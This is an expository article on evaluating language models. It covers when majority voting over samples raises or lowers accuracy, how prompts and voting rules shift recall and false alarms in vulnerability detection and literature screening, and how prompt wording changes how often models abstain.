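Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over three answers raises accuracy to 34%, if ties are broken at random, and a vote over very many answers is almost always right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a vote over very many answers is almost always wrong. This pattern appeared in Chen and colleagues' test, where GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on one claim 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time.

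Adding samples cannot improve accuracy on every test, although the textbook also says that accuracy improves monotonically with their number. The accuracy of a single sample equals the average probability of a right answer. With a very large vote, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. A large vote therefore helps only if that share is higher than the average probability. In the table above, the share is 50% and the average probability is 65%, so a large vote lowers accuracy.

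Voting should therefore suit open-ended arithmetic better than multiple-choice questions. A calculation error can lead to many different wrong results, while errors on a four-option question are spread over only three wrong answers.

### Most questions worse, but a better average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question at least 64 times. Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample:

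| Model | Questions where voting lowered accuracy | Average, one sample | Average, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. With 64 samples per question, there can be only one 64-sample vote, so accuracy on each question after voting is either 0% or 100%. For example, a question the model got right 65% of the time gains 35 points if the right answer wins, while one it got right 16% of the time loses 16 points if a wrong answer wins.

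Suppose, using invented figures close to Qwen's totals, that the vote is right on 37 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 63. Single samples were right 65% of the time on the 37 and 16% of the time on the 63. Compared with the single-sample average, voting gains about 13 correct answers on the first group and loses about 10 on the second, so accuracy rises from 34% to 37%.

The share of harmed questions mostly reflects how hard the test was for these models. A question counts as harmed whenever the vote is wrong and at least one of the 64 samples was right. With four options, at least one sample is nearly always right, so almost every wrong vote counts as harm. The vote was wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. A model that guessed at random would show harm on about three quarters of the questions, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was only slightly above the 25% expected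 from guessing.

Some of the losses were still large. On the worst question for each model, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy by 47 points and Llama's by 46. The average gain was also less certain than it appears in the table. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm the first results, Qwen averaged 31.8% both with one sample and with 64 votes.

GPQA Diamond contained the mixture of easy and hard questions that Chen and colleagues' explanation requires, but Qwen's average on those 151 questions stayed almost flat as the number of votes grew. Such a mixture makes it possible for accuracy to rise and then fall with more votes, but doesn't guarantee it.

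### Agreement and entropy as signals

If evaluators knew which questions voting would harm, they could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna estimates that perfectly choosing the number of votes for each question would raise accuracy over a single sample by 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. To make that choice, evaluators would need a signal that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers.

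The first signal was agreement among samples. The rule drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise it took a 64-sample vote. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always voting over 64 samples, partly because it takes a vote in either case and so cannot avoid a wrong answer that the model gives far more often than any other. It used less computation, averaging 40 to 46 samples per question.

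Agreement among samples also predicted correctness poorly. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the vote was correct on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama was slightly more accurate on questions with less agreement, though its high-agreement group contained only 35 questions.

The second signal was entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy should mean that the model is confident. The rule averaged entropy over whole replies, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Only one token in each reply is the answer, and replies were about 600 tokens long in a later run with Qwen.

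Bahuguna then measured Qwen's confidence as it gave the answer letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically favoured the letter it gave over the next option by at least 780 million to one. The reasoning had probably settled the answer by then, so the letter was almost certain to follow whether the reasoning was good or bad. Across the whole test, correct samples showed somewhat higher confidence. But a voting rule has to choose among samples for the same question, and among those, confidence did not detectably differ between right and wrong ones.

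In an early version of the study, Bahuguna wrote that both signals failed because confidence did not track correctness. Bahuguna later withdrew that general explanation and left the failure of agreement as an open problem.

### Why wrong answers agree

Samples drawn independently from a model can still agree strongly on a wrong answer if the model has a fixed preference for that answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement such preferences could explain.

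For each question, they set aside one run of samples and used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the ones in which a wrong answer won. They compared the winner's average share of these votes with its share in real votes that a wrong answer won. If the winner gets 80% of the vote in the real cases and 72% in the simulated ones, fixed preferences explain 72/80, or 90%, of the agreement.

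For five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, fixed preferences explained essentially all of it on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a set of competition math problems. For GPT-4.1 models, they explained 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder may come from differences between runs, because a simulation that let the preferences vary from run to run more than accounted for it. The GPT-4.1 data were collected through a different process, so the contrast with the open-weight models may have little to do with the models themselves.

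These results support the voting formula's assumption that samples are independent once the question is fixed, and they show why drawing more samples can't remove the error. They don't explain why a model gives a particular wrong answer most often, although GPQA's wrong options were written to be plausible.

The position of an option can also matter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the source of the GPT-4.1 data, found that GPT-4.1's samples agreed 89% of the time on GPQA Diamond, while its accuracy was about 48%. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that reordering the options in the same audit lowered the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement therefore depended on where an option appeared in the list.

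Newer models make consistent errors as well. Bahuguna cites a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% came with at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as expected by chance, so combining their votes would correct fewer mistakes than if their errors were unrelated.

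### Consistent gains on reasoning and fact retrieval

Voting did raise accuracy in a large test on easier questions. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, split the 57 subjects of MMLU into those that need symbolic reasoning, such as physics and accounting, and those that mainly need fact retrieval, such as anatomy and law. They based the split on whether a subject's questions contained equals signs and then grouped related subjects together. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

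| Method | Reasoning subjects | Fact retrieval subjects | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.5% | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 90.4% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Self-consistency, 5 samples | 91.3% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 91.9% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

On fact-retrieval subjects, chain-of-thought scored 1.6 points higher than answering directly, and voting over 20 samples added another 0.9. On reasoning subjects, voting added 1.6 points to the chain-of-thought score. Both gains from voting were statistically significant, and voting scored higher than chain-of-thought at every number of samples tried, from 3 to 20. Voting also raised scores on GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions, but those gains were less than a point and not statistically significant.

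Voting can help with fact retrieval because a model may justify different answers to the same question on different attempts. Hoshino and colleagues cite a question about when planners should carry out a situation analysis. One reply gave plausible reasons for the right stage, and another gave equally plausible reasons for a wrong one. If the right answer comes up more often, voting removes the occasional bad justification.

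Agreement was a useful signal here, as the winning answer's share of the votes correlated with its correctness at 0.40 to 0.46. This is compatible with Bahuguna's results. GPT-4o was right on nearly nine in ten MMLU questions, so its most common answer was usually correct, while Qwen2.5-7B was right on about a third of the GPQA questions. Voting could still have lowered accuracy on some individual questions, which the averages would not show. The researchers also didn't test voting over direct answers, so some of the benefit might have been available without written reasoning.

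### Reasoning models

Bahuguna's study doesn't show whether voting harms reasoning models, because both of its models were small and neither was a reasoning model. An attempt to test three reasoning models through paid online services failed. One was unavailable. Another, MiniMax-M2.7, gave an answer in only 65% of its replies, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The third, Qwen3.5-9B, gave no answers within 4,096 tokens. Counting only the finished replies would have skewed the results toward questions that needed the least reasoning.

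Althoubi avoided this problem by running open-weight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, so only the reasoning changed for a given model. Each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If four wrong samples give 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, or 50%. This figure was higher with thinking on for both models on all five benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it rose from 30% to 49%. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems where both modes made at least two errors, so the rise doesn't simply reflect a harder set of remaining problems.

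Across eight models on MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the model was reasoning. Reasoning had two effects that roughly cancelled out. It made errors more concentrated, which should make voting less useful because a wrong answer can win more easily. But it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. When a model usually got a problem right, voting gave a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

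Giving more weight to confident answers did not improve the vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Voting over repeated answers has mostly produced small gains for frontier models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that a vote over five samples raised GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 questions from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 answers and making no right answers wrong. Claude Opus 4 went from 97.1% to 98.0%, with 13 answers corrected and 4 made wrong. On a separate official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing, because each model repeated its wrong answers in all five samples.

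*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), one of two other studies that report losses, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became less accurate on MATH-500 beyond 15 samples. The paper attributes this to the model being too capable for the task, but capability alone can't cause a decline. More votes lower accuracy only on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. If there were few such questions, the decline may have been due to chance.

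*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that voting helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini, mostly within five samples, but lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5. The reported cause is that voting changed right answers to wrong ones on 23% of the easy problems. If "easy" means that the model usually gets a problem right, this is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because voting should then make a right answer more likely. The single baseline answers might have been right by luck, or the answers sampled for voting might have been worse than the baseline answers. Either would make a comparison with a single run misleading. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

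When the majority vote over a reasoning model's answers is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems, with 16 samples each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

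Correcting those errors requires new answers. Ma and Zhang had each model generate eight more responses and replaced the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More written reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and replaced no correct answers with wrong ones. A stronger model's responses could also correct a weaker model's vote. For the weakest of the three models, though, a vote over the stronger model's eight responses alone was more accurate than using them to correct the weaker model's vote.

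## How prompting changes the share of true cases found

A model that checks code for security flaws, or research abstracts for relevance, has to pick out true cases from many false ones. In such detection tasks, a prompt can raise accuracy while lowering recall, the share of true cases the model finds. It can also raise recall without making the model better at telling true cases from false ones. An evaluator needs both recall and the false positive rate, the share of false cases the model wrongly flags, to notice either problem.

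### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose the model gives each case a suspicion score and flags every case above some threshold. A prompt can improve the model's discrimination, so that true cases score higher relative to false ones. It can also move the threshold, so that the model flags true and false cases alike more or less readily.

Let r be recall, f the false positive rate and b the share of true cases in the test. Then

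accuracy = b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Better discrimination can raise r, lower f or both, and either change raises accuracy and precision. A stricter threshold lowers both r and f. Recall falls and precision usually rises, but accuracy rises only if the false alarms avoided outnumber the true cases lost. This is likely when true cases are rare, so strict models tend to have higher accuracy on such tests. A looser threshold has the opposite effects.

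On a balanced test, where half of the cases are true, the first formula becomes

accuracy = 1/2 + (r − f)/2

A model with no discrimination flags true and false cases equally often, so its accuracy stays at 50% wherever the threshold is.

*On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, given no examples, classified every program in one balanced test as safe. Given 20 examples chosen from its own mistakes, it classified every program as vulnerable. Recall rose from 0% to 100% while accuracy stayed at 50%. A model that classifies everything as safe makes mistakes only on vulnerable code, so its first examples would all have been labelled "vulnerable", which probably explains the swing. F1, the combined score for precision and recall, rose from 0 to 0.667, although the model still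 couldn't tell vulnerable programs from safe ones.

Very small changes in a prompt can move the threshold too. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 12 models judged whether other models' answers contained errors. Listing "error" as the first of the two options raised recall by an average of 16% with one wording of the question and 27% with another. Precision showed no consistent trend. The order of the options hardly affected the strongest models, but its effect varied widely among the others.

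When recall and false positives rise together, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from a lower threshold for answering yes. A fair comparison adjusts the baseline prompt's threshold until both prompts give the same false positive rate, then compares recall. One way to do this is to sample several answers per case and change how many must be yes for the case to count as positive.

### A detector sampled five times

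Consider a detector that flags 40% of true cases and 20% of false ones. The evaluator samples five answers per case and flags the case if at least k of them say yes. If each answer says yes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

P(at least k of 5) = Σⱼ C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, for j from k to 5

With p = 0.4 for true cases and p = 0.2 for false ones, the results on a balanced test are:

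| Rule for flagging a case | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample says yes | 40.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| At least 1 of 5 | 92.2% | 67.2% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 66.3% | 26.3% | 70.0% | 71.6% |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority) | 31.7% | 5.8% | 63.0% | 84.6% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 8.7% | 0.7% | 54.0% | 92.8% |

Combining five answers can raise or lower recall, depending on the rule used. A majority vote raises accuracy from 60% to 63% and precision from 67% to 85%, but it finds fewer true cases than a single answer, because each true case gets a yes less than half of the time. Flagging a case if any answer is yes more than doubles recall, but also flags two thirds of the false cases.

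Sampling also improves discrimination here, because five independent answers contain more information than one, so the two-of-five rule beats a single answer on recall, accuracy and precision. Under the majority rule, the extra information reduces false alarms instead.

The choice of rule matters even more when true cases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 cases are true, a single answer finds 8 of them and raises 196 false alarms. The majority rule finds about 6 with 57 false alarms, and the any-answer rule finds about 18 with 659. Their accuracies are 79%, 93% and 34%, compared with 98% for a detector that flags nothing.

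The example assumes that every true case has the same 40% chance of a yes. If the model always flagged the same 40% of true cases and the same 20% of false ones, all five answers for each case would match, and every rule would give the same result. Real models fall between these extremes, so sampling usually helps less than the table shows.

### Finding vulnerable code

*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of prompts in a realistic detection task. Lu and Lagaisse collected 200 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Linux and the Chromium browser and extracted 13,326 functions from the affected files, of which only about 2% were vulnerable. Four open-weight models judged one function at a time under three prompts. The few-shot prompt used the same examples for every function, and each vulnerable example came with its repaired version.

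A vulnerability counted as found if the model flagged at least one of the functions involved. A pair counted as told apart if the model flagged the vulnerable function but not the repaired one.

| Model | Found, zero-shot | Found, few-shot | Found, chain-of-thought | Pairs told apart, zero-shot | Pairs, few-shot | Pairs, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9.0% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
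| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 34.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.0% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20.0% | 46.0% | 8.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

Including examples in the prompt helped only Mistral-Small, which found more than twice as many vulnerabilities with them. With examples, DeepSeek-Coder found less than a quarter as many as it did without them. The chain-of-thought prompt raised the number found by both Qwen models and lowered it for the other two.

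Mistral's improvement came mostly from flagging code as vulnerable more readily. Without examples, it found 40 vulnerabilities and correctly told the vulnerable function from its repaired version in 11 of 263 pairs. With examples, it found 92 vulnerabilities but told only about 15 pairs apart, so it must also have flagged the repaired versions of most of the vulnerable functions it found.

The F1 scores also suggest that none of the models was good at telling true cases from other functions. Scores ranged from 3.1% to 4.3% without examples, and the highest score under any prompt was Mistral's 5.4%, with examples. Flagging every function would have scored about 3.9%.

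The chain-of-thought results are weak evidence about the effect of written reasoning. The prompt listed five things to consider, such as inputs an attacker could control, but then asked for only a single formatted label, so a model that followed the instructions wrote no reasoning before its answer. The researchers also cut replies off at 384 tokens. The results are better evidence about the effect of adding a checklist to the prompt.

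Well-chosen examples can help a model tell true cases from false ones. On 76 Python programs, half of them vulnerable, Hannan and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 20 labelled programs most similar to the one it was judging. It found 32 of the 38 vulnerable programs with or without these examples, but they cut its false alarms from 12 to 2, raising accuracy from 76.3% to 89.5%. This was a single run on a small test, but a stricter threshold alone can't explain such a large drop in false alarms with no loss of recall.

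On another dataset, 20 random examples lowered GPT-5-mini's recall from 62.7% to 36.7%, while its accuracy fell only from 59.3% to 56.0%. On a balanced test, these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 44% to 25%, so the examples mostly made the model less likely to flag programs. On the same data, Gemma 3 4B flagged more programs when its examples combined similar programs with ones it had got wrong. Its F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.67 and its recall from 34% to 97%, but it also flagged about 94% of the safe programs, up from 10%. Hannan and colleagues count this among Gemma's best results on the dataset, although its accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 51.5%.

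More elaborate prompts also helped in *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025). Prompts that told five models to break the task down or plan first improved detection by 6% to 10% on average, and retrieving similar known vulnerabilities improved it by 4% to 22%. The test contained only 15 vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, so a few changed answers could account for many of these gains. The figures don't separate recall from false positives.

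### Several detectors and one alarm

*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) deliberately uses the any-answer rule. The system runs four agents over each piece of Python code, for security, correctness, performance and style, and calls Claude Opus 4.5 for the hardest checks. It flags the code if either the security or the correctness agent raises a concern. The security agent reaches its own verdict by self-consistency, taking the majority of three answers, so the system combines this stricter rule with the looser any-answer rule.

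On 100 vulnerable functions and 102 repaired ones, the system reached 82.7% recall, slightly above the 81.3% of a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned for the task. Security analysis alone reached 65.7%. Rajan argues that the extra false alarms are worth accepting in a security audit, because a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes time to review.

That argument holds only if the detector does better than flagging everything. The system flagged a slightly higher share of the repaired functions (85.0%) than of the vulnerable ones, and its precision was 48.8%. Flagging all 202 functions would have given higher recall (100%) and higher precision (49.5%). A second rule, which weighted the agents' verdicts, lowered recall to 37.7% and the false positive rate to 35.3%. The system could not tell vulnerable code from repaired code under either rule, though their thresholds were very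 different.

Repaired functions are unusually hard false cases, since a repair may add only a single check to the vulnerable code. The system may well do better at separating vulnerable code from unrelated safe code. In its other test, it found 91.7% of the 121 samples, but all of them were vulnerable. A system that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so this test doesn't show how well the system tells vulnerable code from safe code.

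### Unreadable replies

A detector can also miss a true case because the scoring program can't read its reply. If a share u of the replies to true cases is unreadable, and the model flags a share r of the rest, then

measured recall = (1 − u) × r

If a model flags 60% of true cases when its replies are readable, but one reply in ten is unreadable and counts as a miss, its recall falls to 54%. Excluding the unreadable replies brings recall back to 60%, but that figure covers only the cases the model answered in the right format.

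Lu and Lagaisse scored every prompt twice, once counting every unreadable reply as a wrong answer and once including only functions with at least one readable reply. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder found 14.5% of vulnerabilities under the first, stricter scoring and 15.5% under the second. Its F1 differed far more, at 3.0% and 8.2%. The stricter scoring turns unreadable replies about safe functions into false alarms, and safe functions outnumbered vulnerable ones by about fifty to one, so these false alarms could easily lower F1 sharply. An evaluator who looked only at the stricter F1 would conclude that the prompt hurt this model, though the model found more vulnerabilities than before.

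Long documents make the problem worse. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) asked 22 open-weight models whether full research papers belonged in a literature review. The largest long-context models almost always gave a clear yes or no, but for some others the rate of usable replies fell to about 40%. The researchers had a second model convert free-form replies into a yes or no so they could measure the decisions separately from the format.

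### Screening research papers

Literature reviews are a good test of recall because a missed study can change the conclusion. For this reason, Zabaleta and Lin score screening by F2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. Here some added structure helped. When the models screened titles and abstracts, asking them to check the criteria for including and excluding a study raised F2 by 28.8% over a generic question. Chain-of-thought prompting raised it from 0.681 to 0.708 on full papers. Labelled examples alone did no better than none on average for abstracts, though some strong models did best with them. On full papers, adding a researcher's quoted evidence and short justification to each example raised F2 from 0.551 to 0.633.

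The researchers also combined votes from different models and prompts. With the five best model-prompt combinations, F2 was highest when inclusion required three votes, reaching 0.808 compared with 0.786 for the best single combination. A lower threshold included nearly everything, and a higher one excluded too much. For a second group of ten combinations, the best threshold was nine votes. The researchers had chosen that group for high recall, so its members voted for inclusion more often and a stricter threshold worked better.

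For the actual review, they wanted to miss no relevant papers, so they included a paper if three of the first group or four of the second voted for it. This rule gave 100% recall and 27.5% precision on the test set. Accepting 98% recall would have raised precision to 41.1%.

The perfect recall probably didn't hold for the full collection. The test set came from a hand-labelled sample with only 52 relevant papers, and the researchers chose the voting rule on that same test set. They later checked 500 of the 36,816 papers that the system had rejected and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the system would have missed about 150 relevant papers. The final set contained 1,819, so recall would be roughly 93%, though two missed papers are too few for a precise estimate.

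Examples helped more in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4.1-mini on 9,515 abstracts from ten medical reviews. Average F1 was 0.458 with both zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. It rose to 0.508 with random examples and 0.552 with examples similar to the abstract being screened. F1 can rise through either recall or precision, so these scores don't show whether the model found more of the relevant studies.

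### Voting in error detection

Kamoi and colleagues had three models check GPT-4's answers for errors on three tasks, with 50 answers per task, and compared the recall of a single verdict with that of a majority vote of five (self-consistency). Voting raised recall in three of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left it the same in two. GPT-4's recall rose from 65.5% to 75.9% on one task, and GPT-3.5's fell from 61.3% to 54.8% on another. No change involved more than three errors, so these results can't establish whether self-consistency raises or lowers recall. The single verdicts also came from greedy decoding, which may already have favoured each model's most common verdict and left little for the vote to change.

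A larger vote had a clearer effect on recall. When the researchers took the majority of 12 verdicts, from three open-weight models with four prompts each, recall was lower than the three models' average on all six datasets. On one dataset, the models' average recall was 39% and the vote's was 12%. This matches the fall in recall in the worked example. Precision didn't rise consistently. On two of the datasets it was about 60%, no better than flagging answers at random, since about 62% of the answers in those datasets contained errors. If a detector can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, a stricter rule lowers recall without improving precision.

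Giving the models written steps to follow had equally unpredictable effects. On the task of checking invented mathematics problems, it lowered Llama 2 13B's recall by 37 points and raised Qwen 1.5 72B's by 31. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Retrieving facts

Researchers also use "recall" to mean remembering a fact, which, unlike flagging a case, involves no threshold for saying yes. A similar distinction still applies, because a prompt can help a model produce the right answer occasionally without making it do so reliably.

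Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the missing name or date. They then asked about the fact in two directions, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band first played at that venue. Each direction had two wordings. They counted a fact as known if the model answered all four questions correctly more than half of the time.

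GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to retrieve about a quarter to a third of them. With thinking, they still failed on 11% to 12%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly. It helped with far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. It helped most with rare facts and reversed questions, where direct retrieval was weakest.

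The researchers measured dependability by sampling eight answers per question and estimating how often a model would get at least a given share of them right. A model that usually gets one answer in eight right meets the lowest threshold but not a threshold of seven in eight. Built-in thinking improved results at both low and high thresholds, as did chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4.1, though only modestly. For the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, chain-of-thought prompting made the models more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently. Written reasoning seems to have made Gemma's answers more varied, which is useful mainly to someone who can check several answers and recognise the right one.

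The contrast between the two kinds of model suggests that training a model to think makes its thinking dependable for retrieving facts. But the Gemma 3 models also differ from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in size, data and other training, and Calderon and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive but not conclusive". A cleaner test would compare one model before and after it is trained to think.

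## How prompting changes how often a model declines to answer

A model that can't retrieve a fact may guess or answer "I don't know". The prompt affects which it does, so a prompt can change a score without changing what the model has learned.

### Kinds of missing answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, define abstention as a response that doesn't answer the question directly, such as one that admits a lack of knowledge, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable. They give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. Nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight, so abstention is warranted. If the owner had added that the dog weighs 10 kilograms, abstention would be unwarranted.

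Abstention recall is how often a model abstains on questions it should not answer, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are warranted. As in detection tasks, recall is not very informative without precision.

Some tests instead count abstention as warranted whenever the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, so "I don't know" can be the right reply even to a question whose answer is in any encyclopedia.

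A model may refuse on policy grounds to explain how to make a poison even though it knows the answer. Such refusals are weak evidence of how it handles uncertainty, so AbstentionBench concentrates on questions that have no definite answer. The scorer may also be unable to read a reply because the model answered in the wrong format or ran out of tokens. A program that records every missing answer as an abstention mixes both cases with those where the model declined because it was uncertain.

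Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model to judge which replies were abstentions. The judge was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample, so small differences in abstention rate between two prompts could come from the judge's errors.

### Caution that looks like inability

Two figures describe a model that may abstain: its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. A test that counts abstention as an error combines them:

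score = coverage × accuracy among answered questions

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with two options. An evaluator samples five independent answers to each question and accepts the most common one only if at least four agree. The chance of four or five right answers is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.337

and the chance of four or five wrong ones is

5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.087

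The system therefore answers 42% of the questions and is right on 79% of those, but it gets only 34% of all questions right. Other rules give other results with the same five samples:

| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy among answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority answer | 100% | 68% | 68% | 32% |
| Answer if at least 4 of 5 agree | 42% | 79% | 34% | 9% |
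| Answer only if all 5 agree | 9% | 88% | 8% | 1% |

The four-of-five rule scores 34% on a test that counts abstentions as errors, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A reader who saw only that score would think the model cannot do the task.

Which rule is best depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If k of the five samples agree, the odds that they are right are

(0.6 / 0.4)²ᵏ⁻⁵

or 1.5 to 1 for a three-two split, 3.4 to 1 for four-one and 7.6 to 1 for five-nil. Let a right answer earn one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lose c points. Answering is worthwhile when the odds are better than c to 1, so the four-of-five rule is best if c lies between 1.5 and 3.4. Ordinary accuracy sets c at zero, which makes even a blind guess worthwhile.

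The calculation gives every question the same 60% chance. On hard questions where a model usually gives the same wrong answer, agreement is a poor sign that the answer is correct, so the rule would accept many wrong answers.

A system's measured accuracy can depend on whether it is allowed to abstain. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about simulated people whose plans, self-reports and device logs contradicted each other. The best system, a statistical method trained on labelled cases, scored 80.3% when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The best language model scored 70.0% when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, it answered 95.4% of the questions and got 71.0% of those right.

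If abstentions counted as errors, the trained system would score about 67% and the language model about 68%, even though the trained system is about ten points better when both answer everything.

The language models in that test rarely chose to skip a question. GPT-5.4 skipped 5% to 8% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 skipped none. Skipping improved no model's accuracy by as much as two points. Yang and colleagues point out that a model prompted this way gives only a yes or no on whether to skip. The statistical method produces a number, so the researchers could tune its threshold on other data.

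### A third option on true-or-false questions

Adding even one word to a prompt can make models abstain often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. They added "Unknown" as a third option, although it was never the right answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the harder of the two datasets, GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 69.4% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

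When the researchers removed the option and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but declined to. That is only partly true, because guessing gets half of these questions right. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and k is the share it knows, then

0.66 = k + (1 − k)/2

which makes k about one third. The abstentions also fell mostly on harder questions. Accuracy among the questions the models still answered works out at about 91%, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. The added option made them much too cautious for this test, but they still used it somewhat selectively.

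The models chose the third option almost as often when it was labelled "Cerulean" or "Triangular" as when it was labelled "Unknown", and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models apparently treated a meaningless third option as permission not to decide. This is reasonable for logic problems, where premises often leave a conclusion open, and both datasets contain such problems outside the sample used here.

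Adding an "Unknown" option to four-option questions had little effect. Models chose it for at most 7.4% of the questions in any of four datasets, and for at most 2.5% of medical exam questions.

### Permission, warnings and cautionary examples

Explicit permission to abstain tells a model that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. A warning goes further and makes errors seem more serious. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) includes an extreme warning that the user will go to prison if the model makes mistakes. In the terms used above, such a prompt raises c, so a model that follows it should answer only when it is very confident. Examples that end in "I don't know" suggest that such replies are normal for the task. An agreement rule turns some of the model's answers into abstentions afterwards, without changing the prompt.

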